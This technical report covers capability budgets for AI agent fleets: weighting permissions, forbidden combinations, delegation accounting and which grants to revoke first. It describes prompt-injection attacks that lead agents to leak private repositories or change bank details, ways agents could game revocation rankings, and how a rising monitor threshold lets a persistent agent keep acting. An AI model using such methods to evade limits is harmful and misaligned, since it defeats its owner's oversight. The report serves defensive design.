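# Which permissions to revoke first when an AI agent fleet exceeds its capability budget

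## What a capability budget is and what a revocation order has to achieve

A capability budget is a ceiling on the total authority that a group of AI agents may hold at one time. Organisations that run many agents give them access to code, data, money and communication channels, usually one permission at a time, and the total can grow past what anyone meant to allow. A revocation order is the rule for choosing which permission to remove next until the total is back under the ceiling. Removing the wrong permission can halt useful work or take away the means of undoing a mistake.

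### Agents, permissions and grants

Here, an AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a loop in which the model reads its context and proposes an action, a separate execution layer performs the action, and the result goes back into the context for the next step. Each request is a tool call, which names an operation, such as sending an email, and its parameters, such as the recipient. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines the term broadly, covering any model-mediated request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. Under this definition, reading a file is a tool call, and so is deleting it.

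An agent's permissions determine which of its tool calls should go through. A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as writing to one code repository. A grant is the recorded decision to give a permission to a particular agent, and it includes the issuer, the date and a weight for how much the permission allows the agent to change. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) separates permissions from grants in much the same way. The budget counts grants, so if two agents may write to the same repository, it counts that permission twice.

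A grant is often implemented as a capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined as an "unforgeable ticket" whose presentation proves that the holder may use the object named on it. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) adapts this idea to AI agents, using a digitally signed token that names the agent, the action, the resource, the declared purpose, an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A gateway checks the token before any call reaches the tool. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a capability should state limits on values, any approval it requires and whether the holder may pass it on.

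A capability budget limits what an agent is authorized to do. AI researchers also use "capability" for what a model is able to do, which the budget does not change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can compose a valid request to a stockbroker but has no authority to place the order.

Agents also pass authority to one another. An orchestrator, the agent in charge of a large task, hands parts of it to sub-agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the work, and that a sub-agent should get only the authority its part requires. An agent fleet is a set of agents run for one owner, some of which delegate in this way.

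A sub-agent that receives a subset of its parent's permissions has no more authority than its parent, but delegating this way does not reduce the fleet's total authority. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect authority replication, because a spawned agent becomes another holder of existing authority. In the paper's measurements of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, child assistants had the same authority score as the main assistant in all three permission modes.

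### Why approved permissions can add up to too much

Some permissions are harmful only in combination. Muruaga points out that an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack on coding agents in which a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. The attack combined private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside, which together are known as the "lethal trifecta". It could not be detected from any single call. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends the point across agents. One agent may write to a place that another reads, or may approve access that it does not have itself, so reviewing permissions one by one can miss the problem.

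A fleet can also exceed its owner's limit when every agent stays within its own. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent authorized to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed one purchase. Both stay within their limits, and the owner ends up with two items. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates the same failure in a larger fleet. Fifty buying agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, while their owner tolerated $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. When a shared price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once, checks on individual orders approved every purchase, and exposure averaged 2.4 times the owner's limit. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

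Asking users to approve each permission is a weak safeguard. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. In another of their examples, an agent that summarises the open issues of one GitHub repository needs two read-only tools, but a classic access token with full repository scope gives it roughly 40. Sixteen of those tools can make changes, and the token works on all the repositories that are open to the user. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on aggregation among the main gaps in existing authorisation systems.

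A budget on total weight limits the quantity of permissions but mostly misses dangerous combinations. Suppose each read permission weighs 1 and each write permission 3. Reading private data, reading the open web and sending messages then weigh 5 together, and a budget large enough for a working fleet would allow all three. The budget therefore needs to be paired with never-together rules, which forbid specific combinations. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao include such rules in their policy language, and Parkinson and colleagues put a ceiling on combinations that applies however much of the budget is unspent. Revocation cannot break such a rule, since removing a grant never completes a forbidden set. But revocation does not undo earlier access, and an agent that has read private data may still have the text in its context after losing the read grant. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep counting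 the data against the agent for the rest of the session.

### Authority held and actions taken

The literature uses "budget" for two different limits, and only one of them creates a need for a revocation order.

Mohammadi's budget limits the actions agents take. For each action, a trusted runtime estimates the loss likely to remain after any recovery, adds it to a running total, and refuses the next action that would push the total over the limit. In the simulation, this kept average exposure near half the owner's tolerance at every fleet size. In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, a talk by an Anthropic speaker, Malhotra (2026) similarly argues for replacing yes-or-no permissions with allowances that account for quantity, speed and reversibility. When such an allowance runs out, the agent waits or asks for more but keeps its permissions, so nobody has to choose which ones to revoke.

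A capability budget limits the total authority that a fleet's agents hold, even when they are idle. An unused permission to administer a repository counts as much as one in regular use, because anyone who gains control of the agent could use it immediately. The total falls only when a permission ends or is replaced by a weaker one, so blocking an agent's next action does not reduce it.

Delegation also works differently under the two limits. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an Internet-Draft and so a work in progress, proposes that delegation should move part of a parent's spending allowance to the child, so that the children together can never spend more than the parent had. With repository access, an orchestrator that lets a sub-agent write to the repository can usually still write to it as well, so a derived grant adds weight under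 a capability budget.

Parkinson and colleagues combine the two ideas. Each minute that an agent holds authority above a small baseline uses up part of a budget that refills over time. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline without needing a revocation order. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also revoke in bulk: an agent whose trust score falls below a threshold loses its sensitive capabilities, and below a lower threshold it loses all of them. Both designs respond to the conduct of one agent or one line of delegation. Cutting a whole fleet's capabilities by roughly the amount it is over budget requires a finer rule, and no published experiment appears to compare candidate rules on agent permissions. Most of the relevant evidence comes from operating systems, databases and caches, which remove memory or stalled transactions rather than authority.

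### An example fleet

A small fleet makes the candidates easier to compare. All its numbers are invented. The weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, a scale that Parkinson and colleagues offer as an illustration. Justifying those weights is a separate measurement problem. Deploying software and making payments count as writing because both change something outside the agent. Value is the work lost if the grant is revoked, on an arbitrary scale. The grants are listed in the order they were issued.

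| Grant | What it permits | Weight | Uses in 30 days | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Read the audit log | 1 | 2 | – | Protected |
| G2 | Deploy software | 3 | 40 | 8 | |
| G3 | Roll back a deployment | 3 | 0 | – | Protected |
| G4 | Make payments | 3 | 25 | 5 | |
| G5 | Administer a repository (held by the orchestrator) | 9 | 6 | 6 | |
| G6 | Write to that repository | 3 | 60 | 4 | Derived from G5 |
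| G7 | Read that repository | 1 | 90 | 2 | Derived from G5 |
| G8 | Read the open web | 1 | 30 | 1 | |

The weights sum to 24, which exceeds the budget of 20 by 4. This excess is the overrun. The first five grants total 19 and fit within the budget. The fleet went over budget when the orchestrator gave a sub-agent write access to a repository that it already administered, a kind of step that looks routine to whoever approves it.

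G1 and G3 form the protected set, the grants that can't be revoked automatically because people need them when something has gone wrong. They have no value entry because they are never compared with the other grants. The 4 units have to come from the remaining six grants, which free uneven amounts when revoked. Revoking G8 frees 1 unit, while revoking G5 frees 9, or 13 if the two grants derived from it are revoked too, which is called a cascade.

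### Three tests for an order

Any rule that removes enough weight will bring the fleet back under budget, so comparing rules requires further criteria. The rest of this report compares them on safety, predictability and resistance to gaming. These are working definitions, not a published standard.

A revocation order is safe if no removal makes the fleet more dangerous and the safeguards stay in place. Removing a permission can increase the danger, because danger depends on which permissions remain. If G3 were revoked and G2 kept, the agents would still deploy software about 40 times a month, but with no way to roll back a bad release. The fleet would be worse off even though its total had fallen by 3 units. The audit log raises a similar concern, and Muruaga lists the integrity of the audit trail among the assets to protect, alongside company data and financial transactions.

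The condition applies to every intermediate state as well as the final one. An order with no protected set might remove G3 (rollback) and then G2 (deployment). The final state may be acceptable, but until G2 is gone the fleet can deploy changes it cannot undo. That interval may last some time. Parkinson and colleagues note that revocation takes time to spread, that systems may hold cached copies of tokens, and that requests already in flight still complete. Zhou and Zhang add that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted, so a payment under way when G4 is revoked may still go through.

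A revocation order should be predictable. The holder of a grant should be able to tell when its grant is next, so that the agent or its owner can finish a task or hand it over in time. Small changes in the data should also cause only small changes in the outcome. If G4 had 26 recorded uses instead of 25, for example, the list of revoked grants should stay mostly the same. This is a matter of degree, because a tiny difference can swap two neighbours in any ranking. Swapping G7 and G8 hardly matters, but the fleet loses 9 units or more if a swap brings G5 to the front.

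Finally, the order should revoke everything for a larger overrun that it would revoke for a smaller one, and then more. Suppose a rule revokes G2 when the overrun is 3, but keeps G2 and revokes G4 and G8 when the overrun is 4. Either choice clears the excess. But if the overrun grows from 3 to 4 halfway through the job, the operator has to restore the deployment grant and stop the payments instead, which interrupts the agents a second time unnecessarily.

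Resistance to gaming means that no agent keeps more by manoeuvring than it would by doing its work. An agent might request a grant again so that it looks new, make needless calls so that it looks busy, overstate the value of its work, or split one grant into several. An attacker's instruction hidden in a document could produce the same behaviour even if the agent has no such aim of its own. Related systems already face such moves. Mohammadi warns that a compromised tool can split one large order into many small ones that each pass under a cap, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Parkinson and colleagues prevent one such move by charging for the authority an agent holds, so that the total charge for a risky combination is no lower when the agent assembles it through many small requests. If an agent in a fleet over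 its budget keeps a grant it should have lost, the 4 units have to come from another agent.

Predictability conflicts with resistance to gaming, because a holder that can tell when its grant is next can often work out what would move it down the list. Parkinson and colleagues face a similar problem with the prices they show to agents, since a high price can reveal to a hijacked agent which resources are sensitive. They suggest that coarse price bands may help, but leave the question open.

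## Measure how much authority the fleet holds

The choice of weights affects both the size of an overrun and which grants look worth revoking. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 3 and 9, the example fleet's eight grants would total 14 instead of 24, and the orchestrator's administer grant would make up 21% of the total instead of 38%.

### Putting a price on permissions

Parkinson and colleagues propose the refilling budget as part of a pricing scheme called elastic least privilege. Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the authority its job needs.

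Each agent has a baseline, the authority it holds at rest without using any of its budget. Anything it borrows beyond that uses budget by the minute. Its owner sets an envelope, the most authority the agent may hold without a policy change. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, a list of permission combinations that no agent may ever hold. The issuer, the software that hands out credentials, refuses any request that would break either limit, even if the agent has enough budget for it.

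How much a permission counts against the budget depends first on the weight of the operations it allows. Platforms already rank operations. GitHub's repository roles run from read to admin, and Amazon's cloud service sorts every action into five levels. Parkinson and colleagues reduce such rankings to three classes and give each class three times the weight of the one below. The weight reflects what an operation can change, so reading a payroll file weighs the same as reading a public web page. It is meant for ranking alternatives, and they warn against treating it as a probability of compromise or an estimate of loss.

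Parkinson and colleagues also concede that the absolute values of their weights are arbitrary. This does little harm in their scheme, since its guarantees hold for any positive weights and a bad choice mostly changes how often the owner has to approve something. A fleet-wide cap is more sensitive to the weights. If an administer grant weighs 9 and a write grant weighs 3, revoking one administer grant frees as much of the budget as revoking three write grants. They leave how to calibrate those ratios as an open research question.

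A multiplier accounts for confidentiality. In the example, the ceiling forbids a version of the lethal trifecta: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that changes state or reaches outside. Proximity is the share of a forbidden set that the agent's session already has, and the multiplier is 1/(1 − proximity). It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The third would make it infinite, but the issuer refuses that request before calculating how much of the budget it would use. The multiplier applies to everything the agent has borrowed, so a risky new grant also increases how much of the budget its existing grants use.

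The full cost rate is:

cost per minute = multiplier × sum of (weight × repeat factor) over all borrowed grants

The repeat factor starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, including refused ones, then decays. A burst of requests quickly becomes expensive.

The agent draws on a budget that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each borrowed grant also expires, after at most 60 minutes for a read and 20 for a write. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all borrowed grants at once. In the paper's example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so an agent can hold at most 900 unit-minutes above its baseline in any hour, or 15 units on average, unless its owner approves a top-up. The budget limits how much extra authority an agent holds over time, but not the harm it can do with that authority, since leaking a file takes seconds.

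### Two worked tasks

Parkinson and colleagues apply the scheme to a coding agent whose user has 48 private repositories and works on two public ones. The agent's baseline is reading issues on the public repositories. Anyone can write an issue, so the session already has the untrusted-input property, and the multiplier starts at 1.5.

In one task, the agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, which raises the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, which uses 9 units, and then asks for write access. Because this is a second request, the repeat factor raises the rate to about 14 units a minute, and six minutes of reading and writing use 84. The total is 93 units. Requesting both permissions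 for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units and left write access open more than three times as long.

The other task simulates the reported attack on coding agents, with the malicious instruction placed in a public issue. The agent starts requesting read access to one private repository per minute. Its multiplier is now 3, and the repeat factor raises the rate from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3 by the eighth repository. The budget can't cover a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the issuer recalls all eight read permissions, 42 to 49 minutes before their leases would have ended. By then the agent has held each one for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy the code. The ceiling prevents the leak by blocking the agent's attempt to open a public pull request.

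Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters to make the behaviour visible and say that readers should not treat the simulation as an empirical result. The saving in the first task also assumes that the agent checks prices and responds to them, and nobody knows yet whether language models would do so reliably.

An operator with a fleet-wide cap can use the weights without the rest of the scheme. The multiplier suits such a cap especially badly. A single new grant could double the fleet's total while adding little authority, and revoking that grant would not lower the multiplier, because the properties stay with the session. A plain sum of the weights, paired with never-together rules, avoids both problems.

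### Blast radius along a delegation chain

Muruaga measures authority by the damage its use could cause. In the *Bounded Agents* design, each session starts with a delegation budget that sets six ceilings: depth of delegation, cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, mixing of separate domains, and computing cost. Agents cannot negotiate these ceilings, which can only fall as work passes down the delegation chain.

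Measuring blast radius starts with scoring each resource from 0 to 1. The default formula is 0.4 × the number of people and systems affected, plus 0.4 × how hard the effect is to reverse, plus 0.2 × sensitivity, with each factor scaled from 0 to 1. A user's calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72, sending external email 0.78 and a production database 0.88. These scores are finer than a scale of 1, 3 and 9, but they require a judgement about every resource.

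An agent's maximal blast radius is then the set of resources in its scope whose scores each fit within its remaining allowance. For example, an orchestrator with an unused ceiling of 1 can reach the production database. By default, a child gets 0.7 times its parent's ceiling, so the orchestrator's sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.7 and can touch the shared document but not the customer record, the email channel or the database. After the sub-agent edits the document, it has 0.3 left, and only the calendar entry still fits.

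Muruaga proves that this set never grows from parent to child. The child's scope is the overlap between its parent's scope and its own role, and its ceiling is no higher than its parent's. The child also inherits whatever its parent has already used. Without this inherited usage, if the orchestrator had used 0.6 of its allowance and had 0.4 left, a child starting at zero with a ceiling of 0.7 could reach resources its parent no longer could. The proof also assumes that each resource keeps the same score along the whole chain.

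The theorem limits the damage from any one compromised agent but not the fleet's total, because delegation still copies authority between agents. The write grant that pushed the example fleet over budget would satisfy the theorem.

Muruaga tested the design on benchmarks for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. For AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace, banking, travel and chat tasks, the test harness inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker controlled the model. For InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attack cases, a script checked whether the rules would block each attack.

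| Attack type | Success without the design | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft, AgentDojo | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destruction, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Data theft, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |

The protection also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve blocked actions. Most of the remaining direct harm came from single actions within the agent's permissions. Muruaga credits the reductions in harm on AgentDojo mainly to rules against combinations of actions and to checks that an action suits the declared task, so the reductions are good evidence for those two mechanisms but weak evidence for the blast-radius scores.

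Giving agents fewer permissions also helps, even without scoring. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked security proofs, and gave each agent only the functions its AgentDojo task needed. The attack success rate fell from 48% to 7%. Task completion without an attack fell from 68% to 58%, which was not statistically significant. These results are close to a best case, because the permissions came from the benchmark's own solutions, which an operator would not have. About half the attacks that still succeeded used a payment function that the task required to send money to the attacker. A write grant for payments weighs 3 regardless of the recipient, so the score does not distinguish these attacks from legitimate payments.

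### Combinations that a sum misses

When Muruaga deleted one forbidden pair from the InjecAgent rules, data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. The agents had the same permissions in both runs, so adding up permission weights would have given the same total.

The best-known combination rule is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). It allows an agent at most two of the three properties within a session, and the ceiling in elastic least privilege enforces this limit. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision or start a new session with an empty context.

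Willison has since objected to part of it, arguing in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that untrusted input combined with the power to change state is unsafe even without private data. In the example fleet, an agent that reads the open web and makes payments could send money to an attacker without seeing any confidential files. Operators may therefore want to forbid some pairs of these capabilities as well as all three together.

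When a forbidden set appears, someone has to decide which of its permissions to revoke. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) makes that decision in advance. If an agent would have both database access and a way to send data out, the policy removes the outside channel. The choice can matter even when the weights are equal. Suppose the repository in the example fleet is private and the open web is the only source of untrusted text. If G6 and G7 are revoked, which frees 4 units, the orchestrator can still read the repository through its administer grant, while other agents read the web and make payments. Revoking G6 and G8 also frees 4 units, but it stops new untrusted text from coming in.

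Checking permissions in pairs can also fail. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, describe three tools that may run in network zones A and B, B and C, and A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone permits all three, so their system at Microsoft checks the whole set. In a catalogue of 32 tools under 16 policies, its strict default mode blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples, mostly because it doesn't allow tools cleared for different levels of secrecy to be combined. A looser mode, which only keeps sensitive data away from outbound tools, blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These figures depend on how the catalogue spreads its policies across the levels, so another organisation's would differ.

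A fleet can break the Rule of Two even when each agent satisfies it. Alhindi built a five-agent team to pay a company's suppliers. One agent read incoming email, others checked invoices, and separate agents approved and made payments. Each agent satisfied the rule on its own. Alhindi drew a graph of which agents could pass text to which others, and found that untrusted email could reach four agents that had both private data and the power to act. In 40 runs with a malicious email, the attacker's note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and in 7 runs the coordinator changed a supplier's bank details. Replacing the email-reading agent with a simple parser that extracted only the invoice fields brought both counts to zero. The change removed no permission to pay, approve or read records, so the fleet's weight total would hardly have changed.

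Parisel replaces the sum with the widest gap between any two actions that an agent can perform itself or reach through agents it can influence. The gap depends on how far apart the two resources sit in the organisation's structure and how sensitive they are. In the worked example, one agent can write audit evidence and read a legal hold, which belong to separate halves of the company. The gap is 0.875 against a limit of 0.5. With weights of 1 and 3, those two permissions would add up to only 4. But two actions on the same resource have a gap of zero, so the measure does not distinguish reading a database from administering it. It is also little help in ordering revocations, since the maximum falls only when the operator breaks up the widest pair. A sum is a more practical basis for a budget because it falls with every grant removed.

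### Why properties outlast permissions

If the combination check looked only at current grants, an attacker could have the agent read private code, give up that permission, and then ask for an outside channel, and the agent would never hold a forbidden set of permissions at one time. In the simulated attack by Parkinson and colleagues, the agent tries again to publish about 15 minutes after losing access to its eight private repositories. The issuer refuses because the session still has the sensitive-data property.

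The property stays until someone discards the agent's context. Agents cannot start a clean session by asking for one, and sub-agents inherit the properties of the session that created them. One of Muruaga's own tests shows why the rule needs this protection. The design tracks combinations only within a session, so it let through an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another.

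Persistent properties also block legitimate work. An agent that has handled untrusted text and private code cannot copy any of that code to a public repository without an exception from the owner. Meta suggests planning the order of work instead, so that an agent can browse the internet first and then make a one-way switch to internal systems, with outside communication turned off. When an operator is over budget, revoking a permission immediately lowers the weight total but may not make a session safe to reuse, so the operator may also have to end the session.

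### Sharing a budget between parent and child

If every new sub-agent came with its own budget, an agent could increase its allowance by creating more of them. Parkinson and colleagues prevent this by attaching the budget to the owner's whole line of delegation, so that parent and children share it. The shared budget can still be gamed, because a single hijacked child can use it up for all of them.

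Dividing the account, as Schrock's draft does for spending, limits that damage. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, also splits the budget when an agent hands over work. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own budget by giving a child a negative one. *L3M* (2026) describes lending instead. The system refuses any loan larger than the parent's balance, and the loan returns when the child retires.

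A timeout alone cannot justify reclaiming a child agent's allowance. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a parent agent that stops waiting and reclaims the allowance, after which the child finishes late and uses the same allowance. The system has to find out what happened, settle the account, or write the allowance off permanently. Similarly, if a sub-agent works for two parents that both refer to the same allowance, adding the two references together creates authority that nobody issued.

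These schemes track spending, but the same accounting works for held authority. An operator could give each line of delegation a share of the fleet's budget. In the example fleet, the orchestrator's line holds 13 of the 24 units. If its share had been 10, its administer grant would have left 1 unit, enough for a sub-agent to read the repository but not to write to it. As with refunds, a grant should keep counting towards the total until the operator has confirmed that its holder can no longer use it, because revocation can take a while to spread.

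### Authority the issuer cannot see

All of these measures rely on a complete list of what agents can do. Parkinson and colleagues call this assumption coverage soundness and consider it their most demanding. An issuer can count only the credentials it has issued, but an agent may also act through credentials inside its tools.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent that logs in to an MCP server gains access to every tool on it, with no separate check for each. The tools run with the server's privileges, so a request that looks minor can trigger an action the agent was never meant to perform. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes servers that obtain authorisation once and then store the credentials. If such a server does not check who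 is calling, any agent that can reach it may act under authority someone else granted.

Hidden credentials can make an overrun larger than the register shows. Suppose the example fleet's agents read the repository through a tool server that holds an administrator's token and does not restrict its callers. The register lists G7 as a read grant with a weight of 1, but the agents can reach authority with a weight of 9. The fleet's true total is then 32, and the overrun is 12 instead of 4. Deleting G7 from the register would not remove that authority, since the token would still be on the server.

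Alhindi's system avoids the problem by design. A program on seL4 can act only through capabilities that the kernel holds, and the build process lists them all before the agents start. For the five-agent payments team, that list ran to 60,207 lines, so an operator would need software to read it. The team's membership must also be fixed in advance, which rules out fleets that create sub-agents as they work.

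Most operators will have to investigate their tools one at a time. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, a system that reconstructs and verifies tool interfaces before agents use them, which would help build the inventory. Until an operator knows what a tool server restricts, the cautious approach is to give it the weight of the most powerful credential it holds. That will overstate some agents' authority, and it gives their owners a reason to replace broad tokens with narrow ones.

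## Refuse, expire and narrow before revoking

An operator can bring the example fleet under budget without revoking any grants. Narrowing the orchestrator's administer grant (G5) to write access on the same repository cuts the grant's weight from 9 to 3. The fleet's total then falls from 24 to 18, which is 2 under the budget.

Before revoking any contested permission, an operator can refuse new grants, end existing grants whose purpose is over, and narrow those that are broader than the work requires. Refusal comes first because new grants would otherwise use up the room in the budget that the other two steps free.

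### Refuse new grants at the cap

Enforcing the cap from the start would have prevented the overrun. The first five grants total 19, so the issuer would have refused G6, issued G7 to reach exactly 20, and refused G8. Refusal also sets a priority order, because it favors earlier requests over later ones.

Simultaneous requests can push the fleet over budget. Suppose the total is 18 and two orchestrators each ask for 2 units. If the issuer reads the total for both requests before recording either, both seem to fit and the total reaches 22. Zhou and Zhang point out that the issuer must therefore check the remaining budget and reserve it in one indivisible step.

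Mohammadi builds the irreversibility budget around such a step. Because it limits losses rather than authority, its results are borrowed evidence here, but they show in detail how fleet-wide refusal behaves. For each action that an agent proposes, a trusted runtime follows this procedure:

1. It looks up a charge, c, for the loss likely to remain after any refund or recovery. The charge is the 95th percentile of possible losses, and the agent has no influence over it.
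2. It checks three ledgers, one each for the agent, its workflow and the owner. If reserved + committed + c exceeds the budget on any of them, it refuses the action.
3. Otherwise it adds c to the reserved amount on all three ledgers and lets the action proceed. The second and third steps happen as one.

When the action completes, its reservation becomes a commitment. If the agent cancels the action, the reserved amount returns to the budget. In a capability budget, c would be the weight of the requested grant.

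The simulation covers the fifty purchasing agents over 1,000 time steps. Orders have a median value of about $15,000, and the owner can recover 75% of an order's value on average. In normal trading, each agent proposes an order about once in 2,000 steps. The price alert starts a 50-step burst in which each agent proposes one about once in 20 steps. The fleet therefore proposes about 24 orders in normal trading and 125 during the burst.

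The fleet exceeded the owner's tolerance in all 300 runs with only individual checks, but never with the shared budget, where exposure averaged 0.48 of the tolerance. A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget but causes an average loss of $3,750, so a full budget corresponds to a loss of about that fraction of the tolerance.

The budget kept exposure within tolerance at every fleet size. Individual checks did so with ten agents, but exposure reached 2.4 times the tolerance with fifty, 9.7 times with two hundred and 48 times with a thousand.

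Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which halts the fleet only after purchases have gone through and observed losses have reached the tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance with instant reporting and 2.2 times with a 50-step delay.

Individual checks also let through all of a $1.5 million transfer that an attacker had split into small ones, raising exposure to 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 however finely the attacker split the transfer, because budget use depends on value rather than the number of calls. Limiting each agent to a fair share of 5% of the budget reduced that to $200,000, and the overall limit held even when 40 agents colluded.

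### What refusal costs and where prices fail

With the budget set equal to the tolerance, all routine orders before the alert went through, but only 14% of the burst did. Once the burst had used up the budget, routine orders also had to wait for it to refill. Doubling the budget eased the shortage but let up to 33% of runs exceed the tolerance.

Other arrangements recovered more of the lost work. When one workflow went rogue, limiting it to a sub-budget of 60% raised a legitimate workflow's throughput from 48% to 89%. Letting a separate authority approve up to 50 extra actions per budget period restored 93% of the work after the burst, and added $75,000 of exposure that someone had knowingly accepted. Mohammadi found no good defense against an attacker who spreads a campaign over three budget periods. Resetting the budget each period admitted 72% of the campaign, while keeping one ledger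 across all three periods either halted work or made no difference.

The weakest part of the design is the charge it sets for each type of purchase. When the charges were right, the design let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value. Setting every charge at half its true level caused overdrafts in 32% of runs, with no sign of trouble in the ledger. Setting charges four times too high let through only 5% of the proposed value, which an operator would notice quickly. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance.

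Correlated losses caused a subtler failure. In one test, the event that triggered the burst also cut the recoverable share of each order from 75% to 25%. As a result, 59% of runs exceeded the tolerance, even though every charge would have been correct under normal conditions. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the runtime detected the burst almost immediately. With a five-step delay, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and with a ten-step delay, detection did not help.

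Such bursts are plausible outside the simulation. Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, a single planted instruction led to the same outside action in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it. Agents that share a trigger may well also request the same permission at the same moment.

A capability budget avoids part of the pricing problem because a weight describes what a grant permits and doesn't change with the market. But a register can still list the wrong weight, for example when a read grant works through a hidden administrator token. The simulation suggests erring on the high side, since a weight that is too high shows up as refused work, while one that is too low goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

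To stop all new grants, an operator also has to stop requests already in progress. Schrock's proposed freeze on actions could serve as a model. Each reservation records the version number of the system's current status, and the executor checks that number again just before the action takes effect. If the issuer made the same check, a grant reserved just before the freeze would not be issued after it.

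### Ask the agent to reconsider

A softer way to refuse is to have the agent reconsider. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that blocks any tool call that breaks a limit in the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum of two emails, and these limits never change.

The monitor also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs of similar tasks. When a call would cross one, the monitor holds the call and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and propose the call again if it is necessary. The monitor then raises that threshold by 50% so it doesn't keep interrupting the agent at the same level of activity.

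This rule weakens the limit. After k holds, a threshold that started at T is T × 1.5ᵏ. If T is 10 write calls, the monitor holds the 11th call, then the 16th, 23rd, 34th, 51st and 76th. An agent that proposes every held call again can make 100 calls after six holds and 1,000 after twelve. Held calls do not count towards the total, so a persistent agent never has to stop, and the protection depends on the model choosing not to repeat a held call.

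The thresholds seem to help sometimes. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the fixed limits and a list of allowed tools cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 5.9%. Adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecom tasks of another benchmark, DTap, the thresholds left attack success unchanged at 6.4%. Du and colleagues switched the thresholds on as a block, so these results don't separate the effect of asking the agent to reconsider from that of raising the threshold.

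They also tested attackers who could revise an attack over up to 200 runs per task. The best raised the success rate on the telecom tasks to 15.7%. Every success came from tampering with tool descriptions, and restoring the trusted descriptions lowered the rate to 1.2%. These results provide little evidence about attacks written to make the agent insist.

The rising threshold would not work for a capability budget, because one hold would lift the example fleet's cap from 20 to 30 and bring its total of 24 within budget with nothing removed. Questioning the agent is still useful. Before issuing G6, the issuer could ask the orchestrator whether its sub-agent needs to write to the repository or only read it. Whatever the answer, the request would then have to fit under a fixed cap.

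### When refusal is not enough

Refusing an action leaves the agent with the authority to try again later. Malhotra describes a cleanup agent whose filter failed and matched every workload on a computing cluster instead of a few. The agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds. Malhotra estimates that a limit on deletions would have stopped it after a few tens, but the agent could have resumed once the allowance refilled.

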